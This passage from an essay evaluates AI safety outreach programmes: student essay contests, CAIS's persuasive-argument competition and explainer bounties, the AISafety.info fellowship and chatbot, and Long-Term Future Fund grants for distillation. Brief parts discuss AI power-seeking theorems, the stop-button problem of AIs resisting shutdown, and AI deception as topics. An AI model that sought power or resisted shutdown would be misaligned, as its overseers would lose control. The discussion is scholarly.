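Richardson thought the time would be worthwhile if the contest led a few more people into AI safety careers, or if winning brought researchers opportunities they would not otherwise have had. Richardson judged that both were at least somewhat on track. At the illustrative wage used above, the contest cost about $15,000. If it brought in two people who would otherwise have gone into another field, that would be $7,500 each, far less than a researcher's annual salary. If everyone would have gone into alignment anyway, the money paid for some practice and 48 essays of mixed quality.

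The best evidence of recruitment comes from Berkeley, though the numbers are tiny. Most of the five entries came from students new to the group, one of whom won $500. A couple of the newcomers later joined a summer reading group or came to social events, and one was about to attend an effective altruism conference. Richardson planned to ask organizers at other universities whether they had seen anything similar.

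The contest also gave Richardson a list of names to share with people who wanted to invite the winners to events, and entries to point to when recommending students for mentoring. Richardson later consulted Wentworth, who judged Khoja to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Khoja's entry explained Wentworth's own work, so Wentworth was well placed to assess it. But his opinion of one winner cannot show how well the judging identified promising students, because nobody made the same assessment of the students who lost.

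Several winners went on to work in the field. Khoja does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Khoja*. Khoja is also the first-named author of a May 2026 paper on deterrence in CAIS's *AI Safety Research*. Wu led Harvard's AI safety student group and now does alignment research at OpenAI, as MATS reports. In between, Wu worked with Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center on estimating how likely a language model is to produce very rare outputs.

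Of the winners, Callum McDougall, who won $500 as a Cambridge student, stayed closest to explaining research. McDougall founded ARENA, a program that teaches the technical skills needed for AI safety research, and now works at DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In February 2026 McDougall announced eight new sets of ARENA exercises.

These are three of the 17 winners, and successful people are the easiest to trace. Students who spend their spare time explaining alignment papers are also more likely than most to end up in alignment, whether or not they win a prize. Wu, at least, already had contacts in the field when writing the entry, and thanks Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, for feedback on it. A better test would compare the later careers of students who won $250 with those of students who just missed a prize.

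## The Center for AI Safety's contests for arguments and public explainers

In April 2022, the same month as the Berkeley contest, CAIS opened a contest for short arguments that AI safety matters. The Berkeley contest mainly served the students who entered it, while CAIS wanted material it could use with people outside the field. In August, CAIS announced a second contest, for longer explanations. Each CAIS contest offered $20,000, obtained through the FTX Future Fund's regranting program. AI safety includes alignment, but also other dangers such as AI weapons.

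### The AI Safety Arguments Competition

The organizers announced the first contest on April 26 in *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* (2022) and accepted entries until May 27. They wanted to convince policymakers, technology executives, and machine-learning researchers that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Policymakers might lack the technical background but would care about the effects on society. Executives decide which projects to fund and whom to hire. Researchers know the technology well, and some had already heard about the danger without acting on it.

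An entry could be a paragraph of any length or a "one-liner" of up to 25 words. Entrants posted their arguments as comments under the announcement or sent them through a form, naming the intended audience and giving a source for any factual claim. They could enter as often as they liked, improve on someone else's entry, or submit a quotation. For a quotation, the organizers might pay both the original author and the person who found it. The organizers would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness. They ruled out misleading arguments and did not want arguments for any particular technical approach to safety.

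Under these rules, entering took a few minutes, so the contest drew far more entries than the earlier schemes. The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022), which also published the results, reports over 800 entries. The prize money came to less than $25 an entry, compared with about $188 at Berkeley. Many entries were quotations or adaptations of existing work. Some entrants could not remember where they had found an idea. One asked whether Elon Musk had really compared humanity to an anthill in the path of a road, and another commenter supplied the quotation.

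Twenty-nine volunteers helped with the selection, and CAIS staff then reviewed and fact-checked the entries. Thomas Woodside, one of the organizers, said that the judges ignored entrants' names and the votes on their comments. They did consider who was being quoted because, he said, a line from Stephen Hawking carries weight with outsiders, unlike one from a popular LessWrong user.

CAIS published about 80 entries, roughly the best tenth, in a spreadsheet and divided the prize money among them in varying amounts. The average prize was about $250. The organizers had expected 20 to 40 winners, which would have meant $500 to $1,000 each. They did not list the individual sums with the results.

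The spreadsheet was in random order. When a reader asked for a ranking, Woodside replied that CAIS had too little data to rank the winners accurately, and that the best argument depended on the audience and the point at issue. The organizers had tried sorting the entries by topic, but many fit several categories.

This lack of data matters because the organizers had promised to test the arguments on each audience after the contest and collect feedback. When CAIS announced the results, it described the volunteers' work and the fact-checking, but no tests on policymakers, executives or researchers. One reader showed the document to someone and thought it did not work well by itself. The reader suggested using the ten best arguments in future articles and talks, and suspected that the arguments looked good mainly to people who already knew the ideas. A single trial proves little, but the volunteers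 who chose the winners could easily have overrated the arguments for the same reason.

### The dispute over paying for persuasion

The organizers also posted the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter complained that the contest paid for arguments designed to convince people, whether or not they were true, that it paid for only one side of the question, and that it even asked for one-liners. The commenter accepted that the contest might be worth running anyway, but felt it did not belong on LessWrong.

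Another commenter replied that if the world really was in danger and saving it required political persuasion, then persuading people was rational. This commenter argued that careful reasoning had so far failed to win over the public, that ordinary persuasion had a much better record, and that most of the people who knew the arguments best were on these forums. Someone else added that political movements routinely employ people to write slogans and choose persuasive terms. A critic answered that movements also exile dissidents, so citing their habits could justify almost anything.

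The defense is strongest for someone who is already sure that the danger is real. Slogans can also win support for a mistaken cause, so a slogan's success doesn't show whether its cause is right. The organizers answered that they wanted only arguments that were both sound and effective, and that they would check entries for misleading claims. Fact-checking can remove false statements, but it does less about one-sided selection, because eighty accurate points for a conclusion can still mislead a reader who never hears the points against it.

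Several commenters therefore wanted to change what the contest rewarded. One proposed giving half the money to compelling arguments against prioritizing AI safety, such as the argument that work now is less valuable because more capable AI may later help people think about the problem. A critic called this paying for the other side's rhetoric and feared that the two halves would cancel out. The reply was that if AI is dangerous and readers care about valid reasoning, the better arguments should support that conclusion. Another suggestion was to pay for refutations of the entries. One organizer was open to accepting arguments on both sides but thought the prizes should reflect how useful an entry would be for outreach. The published winners were arguments for taking AI safety seriously.

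The original critic suggested rewarding fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion. Someone asked how a judge could grade that. Persuasion has an obvious measure, which is how far an argument moves people's concern about AI on a five-point scale. Another commenter proposed a multiple-choice version of the Intellectual Turing Test, in which people try to answer as someone with the opposing view would. Readers of an entry would predict what a person worried about AI would say. A high score would show that they had understood the reasoning, whether or not they accepted it.

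The two measures can produce different winners. In an invented example, a slogan raises readers' average concern from 2.0 to 2.6 but leaves their test score at five out of ten, while an explanation raises their concern only to 2.2 but their score to eight. The slogan would win a contest judged on persuasion but lose one judged on understanding. The commenter who proposed the test expected understanding to persuade people as well, but only if the reasoning behind the concern was correct.

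But some readers would give up before they understood anything. For them, the commenter suggested rewarding short arguments that persuade people to look further into the subject. If such an argument was wrong, the reader would have wasted some time thinking about AI, which is less harmful than coming away with a false belief. The organizers could also have measured the arguments' success fairly easily by counting how many people went on to read something longer.

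The moderators decided only where the post belonged. LessWrong's front page is for posts that are broadly relevant, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. The moderators had sometimes made exceptions for prizes, and had put this one on the front page without much thought. After the complaint, two of them discussed it and moved the post to the less prominent personal blog section. They applied the rule because the post announced a contest for persuasive arguments, though the post itself did not try to persuade anyone.

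The move did not end the contest, nor was it a ruling that the contest was harmful. One participant defended it as a modest deterrent that people should face when promoting persuasion, so that they would do it only when it was clearly worthwhile. The post still has 518 comments, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials*, although many are contest entries.

### Where explanation becomes persuasion

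An explanation succeeds if readers can follow the reasoning and judge it for themselves, even if they reject it, while an argument succeeds if they accept its conclusion. A piece of writing can do both, and an honest argument usually has to explain something. The two goals differ most clearly when a sentence makes readers more likely to agree without helping them understand why. Mentioning Hawking's name can have this effect, and the judges counted it in an entry's favor.

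One winning entry shows how hard it can be to separate the two. CAIS later quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and noted that the quotation came from a winning submission. An entry on the EA Forum contains the same quotation, so it appears to be that submission. It begins with a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

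The explanation up to this point is compact, and readers can see each step and dispute it, for example by asking whether each improvement might be harder to make than the last. But the entrant then wrote that history had proved Good right, because far more people now take the concern seriously, and quoted Legg as evidence. Legg had said that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field rolled their eyes at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and that fewer did so each year.

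Legg's remark does not support the claim. It is about whether researchers take the possibility of AGI seriously, while Good worried about controlling a machine far more capable than people. Researchers could expect AGI without expecting to lose control of it. Even if they all shared Good's worry, that would not prove it right. CAIS was more careful when it used the same quotation in August, saying only that it hoped people would stop rolling their eyes at AI safety too.

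Fact-checking might not catch this, since both quotations could be accurate. The entrant also told the organizers that they could shorten the entry by stopping after Good's words. The shorter version would be almost entirely explanation, without the full entry's closing invitation to follow the crowd.

### The public materials bounties

The second contest came closer to paying for explanation. *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials* (Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang, 2022) offered up to ten awards of $2,000 each for work published between August 4 and December 31. Explainers had to combine existing research and ideas from several sources into one coherent piece. They could assume some knowledge of deep learning but had to make sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or visited LessWrong or the EA Forum.

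CAIS expected most winning pieces to take less than half an hour to read, watch or hear. It accepted videos, podcasts and infographics as well as writing, and offered nominal prizes to people who pointed out good existing material. Its examples of work it valued included Rob Miles's YouTube channel and an article on why to take AI risk seriously. The topics it listed included AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and "enfeeblement," the worry that people will lose abilities by depending on AI. When a commenter suggested bullet-point summaries of the example works, Woodside replied that CAIS did not simply want rephrasings of single pieces.

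The purpose was still partly to persuade. CAIS wanted more technologists, researchers and policymakers to take the danger seriously, and planned to reward only material it would be interested in using for outreach. It refused to pay for anything it believed to be false or misleading, but its examples were not always consistent with one another, and it did not expect to agree with every claim in a winning entry. An explainer that left readers well informed but unworried would have met the definition, though CAIS might have had little use for it.

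CAIS judged entries as they arrived and could make an award at any time. This resembled commenters' proposals that the AI Alignment Prize and the Berkeley contest pay for any piece that met a set standard. Until the money ran out, entrants had to meet CAIS's standard but did not have to beat each other. However, the standard was at CAIS's discretion, and entrants could not know it in advance.

One EA Forum commenter thought the awards were too small, because an outstanding piece could take more than 100 hours. Even a guaranteed win would pay less than $20 an hour, and with a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected pay would be below $5 an hour. Another commenter, who knew little about AI safety, offered to write up what an expert explained over a few calls, much as Wentworth's adjunct distiller would. CAIS said it might introduce interested writers to one another, but did not guarantee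 that it would publish the winning work.

FTX collapsed in November, before the bounties closed. Oliver Zhang later told a LessWrong commenter that the scheme was still running with money from a different source, that CAIS had been awarding prizes throughout, and that it would post the results in January. A reader later asked for the results in the same discussion but got no answer, and CAIS did not say there who had won, how many winners there were, or how much of the $20,000 it had paid out.

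Writers could enter by tagging a forum post "AI Safety Public Materials", so the tagged posts give a rough idea of what the scheme attracted. On LessWrong, 15 posts from the entry period have this tag, not counting the announcement. Four are questions and one is a link to a Vox article, which leaves ten possible entries. They include a two-part introduction to AI risk and an essay on why AI systems fail when conditions change. The most popular has 46 karma. But people also used the tag for posts they had not entered, and they could enter work published elsewhere, so the number of entries could be higher or lower than ten.

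### Later use of the entries

CAIS intended the short arguments as material for executive summaries, talks and other outreach. It advised people who wanted to use them in public to learn about their audience and to contact CAIS first. The clearest known use is by CAIS itself, which quoted Legg in the August announcement. Winners had placed the other arguments in the public domain, so anyone could use them without credit, and later use would be hard to trace.

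*AI Safety Arguments* (2023), an interactive guide that Lukas Trötzmüller posted on the forums, covers common arguments about AI risk. Its title is similar to the contest's, but it draws mostly on a researcher's interviews and not on the contest. It also includes counterarguments, and its stated goal is to help readers understand their own view, not necessarily to convince them.

Noah Wilson later ran a pilot study of the kind the contest organizers had promised, testing a different text on an audience. Participants read a three-minute explainer about superintelligence, based on an example by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Afterward, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures measure changes in readers' opinions, not their understanding of the argument.

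## The AISafety.info Distillation Fellowship

CAIS published its winning arguments in a spreadsheet and did not promise to publish the longer explanations it offered to pay for. But AISafety.info, the question-and-answer site that Rob Miles started, already had a place to publish explanations, which volunteers had spent three years building. In early 2023, it needed people to write more of them.

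When a reader of *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* asked whether the CAIS contests had inspired the fellowship, a team member said no. The team member explained that, as far as they knew, the contests had no clear outlet for their output, while AISafety.info had a platform to which Miles could send large numbers of people once the content was good enough.

An outlet helps in ways that prize money cannot. A site's editors can correct a short answer later and link it to related ones, so that it is useful to people reading those pages even if it is too slight to attract readers by itself. But an outlet does not guarantee readers, and the team planned to bring in Miles's viewers only once the writing was ready.

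### One link for every kind of reader

Lists of frequently asked questions tend to be either too long to search easily or too short to answer the reader's question. The AISafety.info team tried to avoid this trade-off with software. The site opened with a few sample questions, and clicking on one showed its answer and related questions. Readers with a specific question could use a search box that matched meanings as well as exact words. If the site had no answer, they could ask the editors to write one.

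AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding appeal from autumn 2023, lists the site's intended readers as newcomers, people who want more depth, people with objections and people hoping to work in the field, so anyone recommending the site could send them all the same link. For the last group, the site kept pages that needed regular updating, such as an overview of what each organization was working on. The team also expected the fellowship to give the writers a way into research. They would learn alongside one another and get feedback on their drafts.

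Writing one answer that suits every reader is harder than sending them all the same link. After AISafety.info published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* in October 2023, a reader with no expertise in AI tried the section for newcomers and got stuck on its opening claim that AI systems had grown more capable. The reader wanted to know what kind of systems these were and what they could do. The team agreed that the section needed more text and links, but said it had to balance filling gaps in the reasoning against keeping the section short.

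Another reader found the expanding questions confusing and called them demotivating. They piled up on the page with no easy way to close them, and the reader could not tell which question had led to which. The team had designed this feature to encourage exploration.

The funding appeal also lists ways the site could do harm even if people read it. Views common in the AI safety community might turn out to be wrong. An answer might also convince readers that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to align, and some of them might then want to build it sooner.

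### Choosing writers by their work

The first cohort had room for up to five fellows, each receiving $2,500 a month for three months, so stipends would cost at most $37,500. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a funder of work on AI risk, approached the team and paid for the program. The Long-Term Future Fund then gave $54,962 for more fellows.

Applicants joined Miles's Discord server, wrote or improved answers until March 6, and then, instead of a proposal, submitted a form showing what they had contributed. The team wanted people who wrote consistently well, gave other writers useful feedback and had creative ideas for developing the site. It measured the feedback partly through EigenKarma, a system that let people reward a helpful comment with a stamp.

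This trial helped the team identify good explainers, which riceissa had said funders would need to do if such people were rare. The team could read the work each applicant did for the site and see how they handled criticism. Applicants who worked on answers for two weeks and did not get a place earned nothing, like losing contest entrants, although the site could still use their answers.

For the second cohort, which ran from July 3 to October 2, AISafety.info condensed most of the trial into a three-day "write-a-thon" on June 16 to 18. It organized the event with Apart Research, an AI safety group, and offered at least five fellowships. People who were busy that weekend could choose three consecutive earlier days instead. Participants could pick from a short list of suggested questions, search for one already in the system, or write about a subject they knew well. They released their articles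 under a permissive copyright license so other people could reuse them.

The team chose fellows mainly for writing good articles and for helping other participants with theirs. Competition can discourage such help, because participants who work on a rival's draft have less time for their own. The organizers therefore asked applicants to rank the people they would most like to work with, which gave participants some credit for help that their own articles would not show. They also wanted one person in charge of each article so that they could tell whose work it was.

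The best four entries won $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry chosen at random won $200, for a total of $2,200. A full fellowship was worth $7,500, so anyone free to take one stood to gain much more from a place in the cohort than from first prize. The team scheduled a third write-a-thon for October 6 to 9, just after the second cohort finished, and again told participants that they might be able to join as fellows.

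By then, AISafety.info had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the LTFF, all of it for fellowships. Two full cohorts of five would have cost $75,000 in stipends, which leaves about $25,000 for extra fellows and other expenses. The appeal describes the fellows as five to ten people working remotely.

### What the fellows produced

Starting in April 2023, the fellows regularly posted lists of new answers on LessWrong and the EA Forum. AISafety.info's second update listed 26. They ranged from "What is AI alignment?" for newcomers to "Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?" for skeptics and "What is shard theory?" for people already following the research. Shard theory is an account of how learning systems come to have values. The fourth update, *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (markov, 2023), listed 16 answers from July, including one on the "polytopes"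 that some researchers use to describe the inside of a neural network.

By the soft launch in October, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. Dividing the $100,000 in fellowship money by 280 gives $357 an answer, which is a poor estimate of what the fellows' answers cost. The fellows must have written fewer than 280 of the live answers, because the site already had a good number before it paid anyone and volunteers kept writing and editing alongside the fellows. That would raise the cost of each answer. But the fellows also worked on drafts and improved other people's answers, so some of the money should be counted toward that work.

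The monthly lists do not solve the problem. Five fellows cost $12,500 a month, or $481 for each of the 26 answers in the second update and $781 for each of the 16 in the fourth. According to markov, the team also put significant work in July into overhauling live articles in response to readers' feedback. The count excludes this work, so the higher cost per answer does not show that the second cohort was slower. Rewriting a misleading old answer may well be worth more than adding a new one.

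### Correcting the answers

Every answer had an edit button that opened its Google document, where any reader could comment. Readers also raised problems on the forums. In a comment on the July list, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the answer about the Alignment Research Center left out mechanistic anomaly detection, an attempt to notice when an AI system produces an output for an unusual internal reason. The center had spent roughly the past year on it. A team member made a note to update the entry.

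An accurate account of an organization's research goes out of date when the research moves on, so nobody had necessarily made a mistake here. A site that is meant to stay current has to keep paying for updates, or finding volunteers to write them, long after the original writer has finished.

The same list set off a longer dispute about an article on the power-seeking theorems. The theorems, which Alexander Turner helped develop, describe conditions under which agents with many different goals tend to seek power. A commenter called CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that the article defined power as the expected utility of optimal behavior, whereas power in the theorems had more to do with how many states an agent could reach. Jannes Elstner, who had written the article, replied with a line from one of the papers, in which an agent seeks power when it moves toward states whose optimal value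 is high on average across a wide range of reward functions (rules that assign scores to outcomes).

An invented example shows how the two descriptions are related. An agent can turn left, which gives it a choice of three rooms, or right, which leads to only one. Each of four reward functions gives 1 for ending in a particular room and 0 otherwise. Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be the most that an agent can earn from position *s* under reward function *R*, and let the power of *s* be the average of *V*(*s*, *R*) over all four functions. The left side has a power of 3/4, because the agent can earn 1 from there under three of the four functions, and the right side has a power of 1/4. Power is defined as this average, as Elstner said, and it rises when the agent can reach more rooms, which was the commenter's point.

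Elstner was right about the definition, but the commenter's second point was more important. If someone picks one of the four reward functions at random, the resulting agent has a three-in-four chance of turning left. But developers don't pick at random, and if they reward only the room on the right, the agent will turn right, regardless of what most other agents would do. The commenter gave the example of a game lasting up to a million steps, in which each possible reward function rewards stopping at one particular step. Under most of these functions, the agent does best by playing for a long time, but a developer who wants it to stop at step 436 can simply reward that.

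Elstner agreed that this limited what Turner's theorems prove about any single agent. Elstner and the commenter then discussed a later paper by V. Krakovna, which extends the theorems to how trained agents behave in unfamiliar situations and does not rely on picking reward functions at random. The commenter admitted misremembering the paper's argument, then offered to add a short caveat to the article's document.

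This check was more thorough than the Berkeley judges could have given an entry in 45 minutes, and it happened because the author was still available to answer. But it also depended on luck, because the commenter happened to have read two of the three relevant papers a few months earlier for an application to MATS. Even so, the commenter was only 85 percent confident in the original objection. A newcomer would most need the caveat but could not have known it was missing.

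The site's writers sometimes changed an article after outsiders challenged it. Algon, one of the writers, told an EA Forum reader that the team had removed a claim about self-driving cars until someone could investigate it further. Algon also promised to clarify that another article was not presenting forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction site open to anyone, as expert views. The team did not plan to keep updating the copies it posted on the forum, so people reading an article there could see an older version than the one on the site.

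### How many people visited

In a comment on the July list, Michaël Trazzi asked how many people visited AISafety.info each month and how many of them wanted to get involved as a result. Two team members replied in August 2023. One, plex, reported about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's addresses, and expected many more once Miles approved the quality and promoted the site in his videos. The other, Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, described traffic as "pretty low currently" but hoped for a fuller launch soon.

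The two replies may describe the same traffic, though they sound contradictory. Twenty thousand visitors is a lot for a specialist site but few for one that hoped to reach a popular YouTuber's audience. The number could also overstate the audience, because the site had a more playful counterpart under the Stampy name, and someone who used both might be counted twice. Neither reply included the number of visitors who later got involved.

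A couple of months later, Kaas gave a lower figure in the comments on AISafety.info's funding appeal: 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, not counting any who came through the soft launch. Kaas warned that this was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, because the team had been working on the content and had made little effort to attract visitors. The team had posted links on the forums. It also ran a monthly thread, *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, where beginners could ask anything, partly to publicize the project.

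If the site had kept attracting 15,000 people a month for a year, the $100,000 spent on fellowships would have come to about 56 cents per visitor, counting each month's visitors separately. That would be cheap if most of them read and understood an answer, but the count includes anyone who glances at the front page and leaves. The commenter who prompted Kaas's figure had asked how long people stayed, who they were and how the site helped them, but Kaas's reply did not cover any of these.

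Total traffic would be a poor measure of some uses of the articles. Algon described them as handy links to share with people who were confused about some point of AI safety. An article that clears up one person's confusion is useful even if few others open it. To find out how often this happened, the team would have had to ask the people who shared or received the links.

### After the second cohort

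At the soft launch, AISafety.info told readers to expect an announcement about a third fellowship soon. There is no public record of one. Lightspeed Grants, another funding program, had offered $75,000 for an additional fellowship, twice the most that stipends for the first cohort could have cost. Lightspeed had not funded a larger request for software developers, and an application to Open Philanthropy was pending.

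Later funding went to the project as a whole. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a grant for general support from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund had already sent AISafety.info $60,000 as a "speculation grant," an advance paid before the full evaluation. A panel then estimated how much good additional money would do at each organization, which led to a figure of $47,000 for AISafety.info. Because the advance was larger, the project received nothing beyond the $60,000 from that round. Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF also supported the site indirectly, through a grant to a group that helped maintain about 15 AI safety projects.

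Meanwhile, the team was developing a chatbot. In 2023 the site used language models only for search, but Kaas (steven0461 on LessWrong) described a plan to have them write answers too. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the finished chatbot searches a collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the user's question. A language model then summarizes these passages, and the site displays the summary with links to the sources.

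AISafety.info called this an "automated distiller" and intended it to answer the many uncommon questions, while people kept answering the common ones. This division makes economic sense because funders are unlikely to pay a writer for an answer that very few people will read.

The chatbot saves work, but its answers are harder to check. When Kwa reported a gap in the entry on the Alignment Research Center, the team could fix it once for every later reader. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so correcting one doesn't guarantee that the next will be right. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot*, which announced the prototype, warned that the chatbot might give inaccurate answers despite citing references. Readers can follow the links to check, but then they are doing some of the interpretive labor that Olah and Carter wanted the explainer to do for them.

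The project eventually ran short of money. AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, opened by saying that Stampy was about to die. The project usually spent about $12,000 a month, but had cut this to $6,000 and was operating with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which would last three to four months at the usual rate. The fundraising page shows $395 in donations, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

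The appeal also shows how far the project's priorities had moved. The team promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy MIRI. With more money, it hoped to make more videos, translate articles, run outreach events and turn the chatbot into an aid to clear thinking. Writing more articles came last on the list, and the team did not mention fellowships, although the project's general donation page still listed them as the main use of donations.

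The project's announcements and appeals don't name individual fellows, so there is no straightforward way to find out what they went on to write or whether the fellowship led them into research, as the team had hoped. The latest public traffic figure appears to be Kaas's 15,000 from autumn 2023. The site outlasted its fellowships by more than two years. Alignment Research Feed, which collects new writing on AI safety, lists an AISafety.info answer to the question "What is a representation theorem?" from February 26, 2026.

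## Long-Term Future Fund grants to individual explainers

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant for extra AISafety.info fellows was one of several it made in 2022 and 2023 for explaining alignment research. Most of the others went to individuals or small groups for projects they had proposed themselves. The fund listed these grants in its payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, which covers the three months before Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* and about a year after it.

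### How much went to distillation

Five grants had distillation or synthesis as a stated purpose.

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Udell | A year of alignment distillation and conceptual research with Team Shard, a group working on shard theory | $100,000 | October 2022 |
| Alexander Lintz | Six months of independent work on distillation and coordination in AI governance and strategy | $69,940 | January 2023 |
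| Robert Miles | More fellows for AISafety.info | $54,962 | March 2023 |
| Jonas Hallgren | Three months to set up a course that would help new theory researchers distill papers | $14,600 | June 2022 |
| Liam Carroll | Six weeks to write blog posts explaining singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, to computer scientists | $8,000 | February 2023 |

The five grants total $247,502, or 1.9 percent of the $13.0 million the fund recommended over the period. Four more grants nearly qualify. Gergely Szucs received $70,000 to spend six months developing an overview of alignment research and starting to contribute to it. Sam Marks received $26,000 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment agendas. Daniel Filan received $23,544 for an interview podcast, and Chris Patrick received $5,000 to write a layperson's guide to AI safety researchers and their recent work.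 All nine grants total $372,046, or 2.9 percent of the amount the fund recommended.

The share depends on some judgment calls. Udell and Lintz were each paid for distillation and something else, and counting only half of their money would lower the share for the first five grants to 1.3 percent. Three borderline cases are not among the nine grants. Simon Skade was to publish what he learned from three months of independent study, Peter Ruschhaupt was to write summaries of AI governance work while exploring a career in it, and Jack Ryan was to evaluate alignment theory agendas. Including their $80,625 would raise the share for the nine grants to 3.5 percent.

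The count also leaves out projects that explain the danger of AI to the public rather than explaining research. The largest of these grants was $100,000 for a video game about the Stop Button Problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Darren McKee received $50,000 for a book on the threat from AGI. Finally, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Even if all of them were distillers, which is very unlikely, the total would be less than 14 percent.

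For comparison, the fund gave Wentworth $180,000 in September 2022 for a year of his own research, nearly three-quarters of what it spent on the five distillation grants combined.

The small share for distillation may reflect a lack of applicants rather than a low opinion of the work. The fund chose among the proposals it received, and it did not report how many distillation proposals it rejected. If only a few people applied, a bigger budget would not have helped much.

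### What the stipends paid for

The fund paid much more than AISafety.info, which gave its fellows $2,500 a month. Lintz and Szucs each received about $11,700 a month, some of which may have covered expenses, and Udell received about $8,300. Udell's grant was as large as the total AISafety.info raised for its fellowships.

These sums reflect the fund's approach to pay. A common rule of thumb, especially for people without a track record, was to offer about 70 percent of what the person could earn for similar work in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 might be offered $105,000. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said that very low pay would drive talented people into industry, while high pay would attract people who wanted money with little supervision. Grantees also went without the office space, health insurance and job security that an employer might provide. After FTX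 collapsed, Habryka was no longer sure of the rule, because lower stipends would lose some good people but leave the fund better able to cope when donations fell.

At AISafety.info's rate, $100,000 would have paid a newcomer for 40 months. Whether a year of a researcher's time was worth more than that depends on how much distillation requires a researcher's skills.

The fund's public record contains too little about results to settle this. The grants to Udell, Lintz and Szucs were the three largest of the nine and account for almost two-thirds of the money. The payout report describes each grant in one line, and neither it nor the next report covers what the three went on to write, so a donor reading them could not tell what the $239,940 had funded. The three may well have written a great deal, since the fund described outcomes for only a few of its grants.

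### Why the fund paid for a podcast

The fund was interested in distillation before Wentworth's call. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the fund manager Adam Gleave called research distillation "generally under-incentivized" when explaining a $60,000 grant to the alignment researcher Adam Shimi. Of the nine grants from 2022 and 2023, only Filan's came with more than a brief written explanation.

Filan hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where he interviews researchers about their work. The grant paid for his time on 12 more episodes and for hosting, editing and transcription, at an average of $1,962 an episode. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, evaluated the application. She had heard or read several episodes and thought Filan asked good questions.

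Bergal's main argument was that researchers say things informally that they leave out of papers. She had sometimes understood research better from a talk than from the paper, as with Jared Kaplan's work on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as they get larger and train on more data. At least one AXRP listener seemed to have had the same experience. In conversation, researchers can also explain why they chose a problem and how confident they are in their conclusions. She thought blog posts already included some of this, so a podcast would add less to them than to academic papers.

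An interview divides the work differently from either of Wentworth's proposed jobs. An independent distiller has to reconstruct the motivation for a result and may get it wrong, whereas an interviewer can ask the researcher. The researcher still has to explain the work, but only aloud, which may suit people who would put off writing an explanation for months. However, the argument listeners hear may not be well organized.

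Filan's application included survey data on how people rated AXRP against other alignment resources. Bergal did not look at it closely, because she was already strongly inclined to fund the podcast. That was a reasonable way to save time on a small grant, but it makes the decision weak evidence of whether listeners found the podcast useful. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the EA Forum version of the payout report, someone from the fund guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for 5 to 20 percent of grants.

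An estimate for AXRP would have been easy to make. If an hour of a listener's time is worth $40, the invented figure used earlier, an episode covers its cost once it saves listeners a combined 49 hours. It would be enough for 25 researchers to each understand a body of work two hours sooner. Even a rough audience figure would have shown whether this was plausible.

Another of the fund's grants is a small sign that the podcast was filling a gap. In April 2023 the fund approved $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to continue work on her learning-theoretic agenda, which had won the AI Alignment Prize five years earlier. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged little with the central theory. He found the work very dense and had not met anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. Because of this research debt, he relied mostly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.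 He had heard that her AXRP interview was a better starting point than earlier material, but it came out too late for his evaluation.

### The Distillation for Alignment Practicum

Of the nine grants, only Hallgren's was meant to teach other people to distill. If skill is the bottleneck, as riceissa believed, training might help more than stipends.

Hallgren began work on a course around the time of Wentworth's post. His co-lead was Callum McDougall, a winner of the Berkeley contest. Wentworth advised them to rebuild the course from scratch, and Hallgren thought it would have been much worse otherwise. They called the result a practicum because it was closer to a study circle than a course and they were not sure what made a distillation great. Hallgren's *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) invited applications from people who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals,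 an introductory reading course, or had equivalent knowledge. The trial run was due to start in the week of September 16, soon after CAIS opened its contest for public explainers.

The organizers modeled the six weeks on the scientific method. Participants would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful, write a distillation based on it, and then review how it had gone.

- In week one they would discuss why distillations are valuable and how to judge the effect of one.
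- In week two they would look at how successful researchers write, and take apart foundational papers from several technical fields to see what made them compelling.
- Week three covered understanding the source, including how to review the literature and break down a complex idea.
- In weeks four and five they would write a rough version and then a full post, with feedback from their group.
- In week six they would revise their hypothesis and consider how to make a living from distillation.

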